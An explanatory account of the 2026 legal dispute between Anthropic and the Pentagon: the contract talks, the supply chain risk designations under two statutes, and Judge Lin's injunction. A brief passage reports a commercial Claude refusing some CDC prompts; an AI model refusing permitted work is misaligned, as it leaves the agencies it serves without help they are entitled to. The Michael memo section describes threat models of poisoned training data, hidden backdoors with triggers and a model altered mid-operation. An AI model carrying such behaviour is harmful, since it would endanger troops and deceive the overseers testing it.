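# The March 2026 injunction against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic

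## How the Pentagon came to use Claude, and what a supply chain risk designation is

On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco, blocked three measures that the US government had taken against the AI company Anthropic. President Donald Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration and the court papers call the Department of War), had announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon had then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that someone could use a supplier's products to sabotage or manipulate government systems. The government had never before given this label to an American company. Anthropic had publicly refused to let the military use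 its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Lin found that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids.

### Claude in government before the dispute

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. It can also carry out tasks by itself when given access to other software. Anthropic began selling such models in early 2023, and the military got them mostly through other companies. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces. Anthropic had already stated in June 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models, the most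 advanced general-purpose models, on classified government networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The models can analyze documents marked Top Secret, among other tasks. They ran on partners' platforms. Anthropic delivered each new model finished, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested it before approving it for use. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to write software, so an agency could depend on Claude without having a contract with Anthropic. Reported military uses include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

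The government vetted Anthropic more than once. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects, after 18 months of checks. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude under the federal security program for cloud services, at the highest levels for unclassified information. A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Three other American AI companies signed contracts with the same limit, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of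 government.

Anthropic's contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare applied to Claude Gov throughout this period. In her final judgment of 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk in the company before 2 March 2026. Much of the evidence that there were no earlier problems comes from Anthropic's executives, and the government did not rebut it. One executive testified that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

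### Three layers of restriction

Language models sometimes produce results their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Anthropic guards against this in the public version of Claude with training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy.

Training shapes what Claude will do. Anthropic trains it to follow a written "constitution" of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Anthropic has also disabled some tasks entirely, including making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The real-time safeguards monitor how people use Claude and can sometimes intervene when they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful. Under the usage policy, customers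 promise not to use Claude for certain purposes.

Claude Gov differs from the public version in the last two layers. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model. Its usage policy is looser. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it kept the two limits. The limit on autonomous warfare covers uses in which the model would pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike, all without a human. For the Pentagon's work, both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

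The effects of training stay in the model wherever it is used, so Claude may decline a request. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the San Francisco court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness. The Washington appeals court gave more weight to refusals of government requests and counted them in the Pentagon's favor.

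### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began to demand that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic would not give up the two limits. Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. An agency that distrusts a contractor can also suspend it or "debar" it, which means banning it from federal contracts for a long period. The contractor normally gets advance notice and a formal process for objecting. Other contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, unless they are buying an off-the-shelf product.

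On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes the power as rarely used. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts it with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, applies only to the Pentagon. It originated in a defense bill for 2011. The Senate Armed Services Committee was worried that the globalization of the computer industry had left military networks open to attack, particularly through counterfeit or malicious code that suppliers might slip into their products. Congress defined supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" could sabotage a national security system, maliciously add a function nobody wanted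 or "subvert" the system in some other way, in order to spy on, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons.

The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713 of Title 41, which the US Congress enacted in the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). Its definition covers the danger that "any person" could sabotage the technology, maliciously add a function nobody wanted, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Unlike Section 3252, the definition doesn't use the words "adversary" or "degrade". It is enough that the person would "manipulate" how the product works, which on a plain reading could include changing its behavior without damaging it. Section 4713 also covers a far broader range of technology.

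| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Technology covered | National security systems and information technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including cloud services, telecommunications and software |
| Steps before an exclusion | Consult procurement or other relevant officials; make a written determination; notify Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from two senior officials; give the supplier notice and 30 days to answer; make a written determination; notify Congress |
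| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency may act first and give notice later |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the Washington appeals court, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Both statutes require the same main findings in the written determination. The official must find that national security requires the exclusion because it would reduce the supply chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures" could not reasonably achieve this. The official's notice to Congress must also discuss which less intrusive measures the agency considered and why they were inadequate, and it is not enough to state that none existed.

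The statutes differ on the supplier's role. Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to warn the company or hear from it. The San Francisco court supposed that this was because most hostile actors are foreign and have no right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Congress relied instead on checks inside the Pentagon, which it loosened in December 2024. Until then, the Secretary had needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The amended law requires only consultation. However, the Pentagon's procurement regulations still required the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment when it designated Anthropic.

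Section 4713 normally requires the agency to tell the supplier about the recommendation, and the information behind it so far as national security allows, before deciding. If the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and give notice afterward, as soon as practicable. It must then promptly consider any reply from the supplier and change its decision if the reply warrants it. The agency must review each determination every year. Congress originally set the power to expire after five years, but Section 4713 was still part of the law in August 2026, according to the United States Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

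Both statutes let an agency take a few specific actions in its own purchasing, but a designation does not by itself outlaw a company's products. The agency may reject a bidder that fails its supply chain standards or rates poorly on supply chain risk, and it may tell a contractor to exclude the company from a subcontract. Section 4713 also lets an agency find that the company is not a "responsible source", the general test of fitness for federal contracts. Actions under Section 3252 can cover only the Pentagon's national security systems and the items bought for them. The San Francisco court noted that the section does not let the Secretary bar a company from other agencies, or order contractors to drop it in work unrelated to those systems.

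The 2018 act also allows a supplier to be excluded across the whole government, through a process separate from Section 4713. A council of agencies must recommend the exclusion, the supplier gets 30 days to respond, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence must each issue orders for their part of the government. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited this or any other statute when they announced their measures against Anthropic on 27 February.

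The record is fairly clear about whom Congress had in mind for Section 3252. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the new power described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers designed both statutes to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. That purpose is less clear from the text of Section 4713, which covers "any person", American or foreign, and mentions foreign ownership only in a rule that it cannot be the sole ground for an exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reports that until March 2026 the government had applied the label only to companies from adversary nations, such as the Chinese telecommunications maker Huawei.

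### How a court reviews such measures

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because Congress assigned challenges to the two kinds of designation to different courts. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in San Francisco, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Only the appeals court in Washington could hear its challenge to the Section 4713 designation, and the Supreme Court could review that court's decision.

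The Administrative Procedure Act is the general statute for challenging what federal agencies do. It applies to "final" actions, meaning those that complete an agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. The judge reads the administrative record, the file of material behind the agency's decision. The judge sets the action aside if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way.

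The Supreme Court settled the meaning of that last phrase in 1983, in a case about car safety rules. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to pass as a difference of view or as expertise. A judge may have to uphold a decision even if she thinks it unwise, but the agency must give its real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a decision by the Department of Commerce because the evidence did not match the explanation, and Lin drew on that case in her March order.

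Congress wrote a nearly identical list of grounds into the 2018 act for Section 4713. It added one, that the decision lacks "substantial support" in the record, and allowed the government to show the judges classified material that the supplier never sees. The legal tests in the two lawsuits were therefore similar. The statutes differ more in how they define the risk and in what they require the agency to do first.

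A lawsuit takes months or years, and a company may not be able to wait. It can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the disputed conduct while the case goes on. The Supreme Court calls this an extraordinary remedy and requires a clear showing on four points:

- The company is likely to win its case in the end.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later payment could not make good. Courts treat the loss of constitutional rights this way, and lost business can count too if the company has no way to recover the money.
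- The balance of hardship between the two sides tips in its favor.
- The order is in the public interest. When the opponent is the government, courts weigh this point together with the balance of hardship.

Even a company that meets the test may have to wait for relief, because a court can grant a stay, which suspends an order while the losing side asks a higher court to intervene. To get the preliminary injunction in March, Anthropic had to show only that it would probably win the case. In August it won most of its claims outright by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties don't dispute the facts that matter.

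## The contract talks over "all lawful uses", autumn 2025 to 26 February 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a new platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the Washington appeals court, the Pentagon insisted for the first time on a term allowing "all lawful uses". The term would have applied to every version of Claude and given contractors and subcontractors the same freedom as the Pentagon. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

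Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were already poor. The company had lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticized Trump's policy on chip exports. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who made his name as an aggressive dealmaker at Uber, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026). The two exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months from 4 December 2025. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, testified that the talks remained "cordial and amicable", and Michael did not dispute this in his declarations to the San Francisco court.

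### Why Anthropic kept the two limits

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, gave the fullest public explanation of the limits. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons for now, mainly because he did not consider today's most advanced models reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He also wanted oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon had not accepted.

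Anthropic made two arguments about surveillance. The first was again technical, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and so break civil liberties laws by accident. The second was about gaps in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for huge numbers of people at once. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

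Because of this second argument, a promise to obey the law could not settle the dispute. The Pentagon's term already excluded illegal uses of Claude, so the two limits mattered only where the law allowed something that Anthropic did not want Claude to do.

In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. That describes the weapons argument fairly but fits the surveillance argument less well, because a more reliable Claude would not remove the worry about lawful mass surveillance and might make it worse. On surveillance, Anthropic was also judging what the law ought to allow, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to make such judgments for it.

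Anthropic also argued that it had never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy, and that giving up these two limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had started the company. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He repeatedly said that if the Pentagon decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier, he would respect that and help it make an orderly move to another.

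### The Pentagon's case against a vendor veto

The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on what the armed forces may do, and that no company may add its own. It would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", a statement the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its March order. In one email Michael referred to "the threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful use. In February he complained to the press that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing "Department of War things".

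Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memorandum was one of three on AI, data and innovation that the Pentagon issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense One (2026), a military news site, took the clause to mean that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines.

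Hegseth's view of the risks was nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model follow human intentions. He wanted the military to have vendors' newest models within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects was developing AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth did not specify in the memorandum whether a person would have to approve each strike.

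In a speech on 12 January he also promised that the Pentagon's "AI will not be woke" and announced that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced in early February that a version of ChatGPT would join too, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By 24 February Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying the new network, according to Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press.

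That strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position, but only to a limited extent. At this stage OpenAI was offering ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for unclassified tasks. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in San Francisco in March. The Pentagon could easily do without Claude on GenAI.mil, but replacing it in classified work would take time.

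To illustrate what the Pentagon meant by a veto, Michael later testified that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to get permission for an exception to one of the limits. In the Michael memo, his written case for the designations, he had described this as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role, and told the San Francisco court that it had proposed contract language expressly giving up any authority over how the government conducts its missions. Lin interpreted the remark at the meeting as an offer to waive a limit in particular circumstances, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

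Both accounts may be accurate. The existing policy was a flat ban, so for Anthropic a procedure for exceptions was a concession. A commander who needed an exception during an attack would still have had to wait for a company executive to answer the phone and agree. This problem could arise only for uses covered by the two limits, and a refusal would have bound the Pentagon only by contract.

### The argument goes public

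In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He wanted "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent what he called AI-enabled totalitarianism. He discussed the same subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. The press also published accounts of the talks from unnamed people familiar with them, and reported Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

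Amodei and Michael, the negotiators, both disliked the coverage and wrote about the "noise" in their emails. Amodei also objected to public statements by senior administration officials. The government and Anthropic later disagreed in court about how much this publicity contributed to the measures against the company. In its August judgment, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record contained no discussion of a supply chain risk, or of Anthropic being untrustworthy, until after the talks had become public.

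### A question about a military operation

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then heard that Anthropic had questions about the military's use of its AI in the operation, and grew concerned that the company did not support the Pentagon's aims, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026).

Michael gave the government's version in a declaration of 17 March. He testified that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while speaking to a vendor whose software supports Pentagon operations. In his memo he complained that this had happened during active military operations, and said the existing contract clearly permitted the use. Lin's accounts of the facts do not identify the operation or describe what Claude did in it, so the connection with Venezuela comes from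 press reports.

The record also does not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the job, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not point to any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Before Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and the government does not dispute this. Amodei also wrote in his public statement that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

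Lin described the episode as one executive's question to another company. The D.C. Circuit described it as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, which left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The Pentagon's practical concern was reasonable, since a commander who relies on a tool needs to know in advance that it will work and that its supplier accepts the use. But on Lin's findings, the episode looks more like a question, which Amodei had answered.

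### The meeting of 24 February

By late February the talks had deadlocked. On Tuesday 24 February Amodei and Heck met Hegseth and other officials in Washington. Heck later described the meeting under oath, and the government did not contest her account.

Hegseth at first praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and told the visitors that he would love to work with the company. He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

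Hegseth ended the meeting with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to supply what is needed for national defense. Hegseth would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the two limits. In public, Anthropic described the meeting only as a continuation of "good-faith conversations".

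The threats to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act both pressed the company to give up the same two limits, but they implied conflicting views of it. A supply chain risk designation implies that the government is safer without the product. The Defense Production Act would have required the Pentagon to find that Claude was essential. A government might well need a product and distrust its maker, but it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying military systems.

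In her March discussion of due process, Lin treated the contradiction as a sign of how little warning Anthropic had received, since Hegseth was still threatening a measure that implied the reverse three days before he announced the designation. She also counted it as evidence that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext, because it was hard to reconcile with the danger Michael described in his memo a few days later. In her August judgment, she again cited the threat as inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

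### Amodei's refusal

The two sides kept exchanging drafts after the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 February Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" toward preventing the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It added that it was not walking away from the negotiations. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was trying to bully a leading American company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

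Amodei published his reply the same day. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and may choose contractors who share its vision. He stressed what Anthropic had done for national security, including giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He said that, to his knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. He called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory".

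He strongly preferred to keep serving the military with both limits in place. If the Pentagon decided to drop Claude, Anthropic would help it switch to another provider without disrupting operations, and would keep its models available for as long as the switch took. But he wrote that the threats "do not change our position: we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

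## The ban, the boycott and the two designations, 27 February to 6 March 2026

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and that the government would not do business with the company again. He allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that already used its products, but did not say which other agencies qualified. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

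Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it had put American troops in danger by trying to force the Pentagon to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. His federal ban went far beyond the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in March that it would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. But the ban covered only the government's own use, and Trump gave private companies no instructions.

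A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced the contractor boycott: "effective immediately", no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department could switch to "a better and more patriotic service". Hegseth called the decision "final".

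Read literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would stop a military supplier not only from buying Claude but also from renting the company an office, selling it computing power or investing in it. Google owns more than 10% of Anthropic, according to the ownership disclosure in Anthropic's Washington brief, and supplied its Gemini models to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Hegseth gave contractors no phase-out period, although the Pentagon could keep using Claude for six months.

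He justified all this partly on security grounds, writing that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. But he also accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the terms as "safety theater".

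### Two letters dated 3 March

The contract talks continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with new contract language attached, and wrote "I think we are very close here". He hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, both dated 3 March, that made the designation formal under two statutes.

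In the Section 3252 letter, Hegseth said that Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk in the Pentagon's national security systems, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The letter excluded the company from supplying those systems as a contractor or subcontractor, immediately and with no end date. Anthropic had 30 days to appeal, but Hegseth did not tell it what facts he had relied on. He also did not mention the posts of 27 February or explain how the exclusion was compatible with six more months of service.

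The Section 4713 letter was broader. Hegseth applied it to "all" of Anthropic's products and services that the statute covers and invoked "all" the actions the statute permits. The government later told the Washington appeals court that the effect was to bar Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon and to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon also canceled its 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

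Hegseth skipped Section 4713's usual notice period by invoking its exception for urgent cases. He did so in one sentence of a written determination that Anthropic did not see until 19 March.

The Pentagon announced on Thursday 5 March that it had "officially informed" Anthropic's leaders, Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press reported. A senior official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). Amodei wrote that the two sides had been having productive conversations for several days. Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation, Fortune (2026) reported.

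Michael's email is hard to reconcile with the letters. A contract could settle who decides how the military uses Claude, but it would not make a likely saboteur trustworthy. If a few more edits to the text could have ended the dispute, the Pentagon's main concern was probably the contract terms.

Semafor reported another explanation for the timing. On 4 March The Information, a technology news site, published Amodei's message to his staff, which also attacked the administration. Semafor's sources said that officials were furious and that the leak encouraged them to carry out their threat. The leak may well have hardened attitudes before the public announcement. But if the dates on the documents are right, it cannot explain the decision itself, because Hegseth signed the determination the day before the leak. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in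 the record that the government knew of the message when he signed it.

### The reasoning in the Michael memo

Hegseth made the formal designations on the joint recommendation of the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer. They attached the Michael memo, a four-page risk analysis. The San Francisco court dates the memo to 2 March, three days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Anthropic first saw it in mid-March, when the government filed it in court.

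In their Section 3252 recommendation, the officials first argued that Anthropic could subvert its product because it kept "the ability and necessity to continuously update" it. Unlike a truck maker, which delivers a finished product, an AI company keeps delivering new versions, and each one is another opportunity for tampering.

Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that someone with privileged access and bad intentions could "subtly poison the training data" by adding examples that teach the model a harmful behavior. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. In his account, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways to get into or control the system). Anthropic might therefore, he argued, disable Claude or alter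 its behavior before or during a military operation.

Most of this would apply to any AI developer, so Michael also had to explain why the Pentagon should fear Anthropic in particular. He described a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" that had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat" in stages:

- The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does.
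- It rose further when, by Michael's account, the company asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- In the final weeks Anthropic used the talks for its own public relations and began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", although private negotiations were still under way.
- An Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation "further compounded" this hostile posture.

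The security concern is serious because a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them everything it will do. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Testers can try only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used, and someone who planted a harmful behavior could tie it to a trigger the testers would never think of. The buyer therefore has to trust the maker to some extent. Anthropic had publicly refused to support certain lawful military uses, and it trains its own principles into Claude. On CNBC, Michael objected to a supplier's different policy preferences being "baked into the model", as quoted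 in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Sabotage could also happen without any planning by Anthropic's leaders. In a podcast interview, Michael raised the possibility that one rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). If that happened in combat, soldiers could die before anyone understood why. Both statutes concern the risk that someone "may" commit sabotage, so officials do not have to uncover a plot before acting.

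Anthropic answered the part of the argument about control after delivery with testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. He said the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's classified systems. A delivered model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software but has to train a complete replacement. Michael did not dispute any of this. Anthropic therefore could not have switched Claude off during a battle, and any "drift" could appear only in a new model that the Pentagon had tested and approved.

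Poisoning before delivery is harder to rule out, and the government later concentrated on that danger. But every developer of such models poses that risk, and a rogue employee could work at any of them. Michael did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would be inadequate. His memo distinguished Anthropic by its supposed motive, citing its negotiating position, one executive's question and its public statements. Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. That is a good answer to the suspicion that its leaders were planning sabotage, but it does not address the risk of a rogue employee.

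The memo gives reasonable grounds for caution about AI suppliers in general, but weak grounds for singling out Anthropic as dangerous. The judges disagreed about how much that mattered. Lin considered the complaints about the press direct evidence of an unlawful motive, whereas the D.C. Circuit held in September that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

### The order to remove Claude within 180 days

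Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, implemented the designations in a memorandum to senior leaders. She ordered every part of the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products and to remove them from all systems and networks within 180 days. Officials also had to strike the company from the lists of approved products and vendors. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in work on Pentagon contracts, and contracting officers had to add the restriction to all current and future contracts.

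The memorandum almost certainly dates from 6 March, although the San Francisco court gives 5 March in both its March order and its August judgment. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* both report 6 March, and journalists at both organizations saw the document. A senior Pentagon official confirmed to CBS News that its copy was authentic. Anthropic also gives 6 March in its Washington brief. According to CBS News, the Pentagon distributed the memorandum on Monday 9 March.

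The Section 3252 designation covered only national security systems, but Davies wrote that Anthropic's AI presented "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in all Pentagon systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. She warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter".

Only Davies could grant exemptions, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", as quoted by Reuters. The exempted activity had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations, with no viable alternative to Claude. The office requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

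The exemptions had a practical purpose. The United States had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the posts, and the military was still using Claude. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that its main task was to pick out relevant information from large volumes of intelligence reports. The phase-out makes it harder to believe that officials thought sabotage was imminent, but it does not prove that the Pentagon's fears were insincere, because suddenly removing Claude in wartime could also have endangered troops.

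The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 2 April, after Lin's injunction, Davies issued a nearly identical memorandum that moved the deadline to 29 September and left out the words "unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

### One contractor under all the measures

Suppose a company makes radios for the Army and also sells them to hikers. It uses Claude only to run a chatbot that answers the hikers' questions. In her March order, Lin used a customer service chatbot like this to show how broad Hegseth's post was.

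| Measure | What it covered | The company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban, 27 February | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | Allowed, because the ban did not apply to private companies |
| Contractor boycott, 27 February | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Prohibited at once; the company would have to give up either Claude or its Army business |
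| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Supplies for the Pentagon's national security systems | Allowed, because it is not part of such a system |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Supplies to the Pentagon, and contractors' work on Pentagon contracts | Allowed, because it does no work on a Pentagon contract |
| Removal memorandum, 6 March | Pentagon systems, and contractors' work on Pentagon contracts | Allowed, for the same reason |

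Only the boycott affected the chatbot. Government lawyers conceded on 24 March that the boycott had no legal effect, but the company could not have known that when it read Hegseth's post. By 6 March officials were describing a narrower restriction. According to Semafor, Michael said on a podcast that day that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons for him with Claude, but that if Boeing wanted to build commercial jets with it, "have at it". Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, Axios reported.

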